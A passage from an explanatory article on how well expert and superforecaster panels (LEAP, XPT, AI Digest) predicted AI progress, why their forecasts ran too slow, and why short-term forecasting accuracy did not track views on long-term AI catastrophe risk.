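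The 2016 group's balanced record also depends on when Alexander checked it. The group's median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066, which nobody could score in 2023. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, about 40 years ahead of the forecast. The 2022 group's forecast of 2037 was also too late, but by much less.

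### Why careful panels were too slow

A reasonable forecast can still miss. Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the old trend leads to a score of 30%, the new one leads to 90%, and both are equally likely, someone who says 60% will be wrong either way, and a panel that reasons like this will miss in the same direction. The faster trend continued, so everyone who hedged was too low, and all of those misses came from a single surprise.

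Todd also thinks he treated progress on benchmarks as additive when it was closer to multiplicative. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it will be 32% after two years. Someone who sees it rise two points in the first six months and expects the same rise every six months will predict 10%.

Old information also pulled forecasts down. AI Digest's survey gave people a starting figure for company revenue that was months out of date. Panellists also extrapolate from the public record, which is always behind what AI companies already have. LEAP's rules probably make this worse, because panellists leave a question blank if they have inside information about it.

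Superforecasters' habits may also have worked against them. Expecting little change usually works well in geopolitics, and it worked for many of the XPT's questions about rare events. It worked badly for AI benchmark scores, which had started to change quickly. Alexander cites an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus that is consistent with this. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on 56 questions about AI, but the margin was only 70% as large as on its questions overall. AI may be unusually hard to forecast, though the site may also have picked harder questions about it.

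A more representative panel could still have all of these problems, because none of them comes from surveying too few people or reporting their views unfairly. LEAP's four groups of experts rarely differed much, so changing the mix of professions would not have made the forecasts much more accurate.

### Short-run accuracy and long-term risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that the views of the best short-term forecasters would show which estimates of long-term risk were right. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

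The test may have been too weak to find a link between forecasting skill and opinion. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is how consistently the test would score the same people. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the reliability 0.25, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.15, which is about the smallest that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which makes a link harder to detect. And the 38 questions covered topics ranging from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so a high score might be weak evidence that someone understands AI.

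Even a perfect test of short-term AI forecasting would not settle much of the disagreement about risk. A forecast of catastrophe depends on how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how they respond to warnings. LEAP separated the first of these from the others in its ninth survey by asking experts to assume a rate of progress to 2030 and then estimate the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

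An expert who agreed with both figures and went from expecting slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate of the risk fivefold, but would still think such a catastrophe unlikely. Another expert could have predicted every benchmark correctly and put the risk at 60% because they believed nobody would be able to control such systems. Benchmark results would show that both were right about the speed of progress, but couldn't settle their disagreement about control.

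The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
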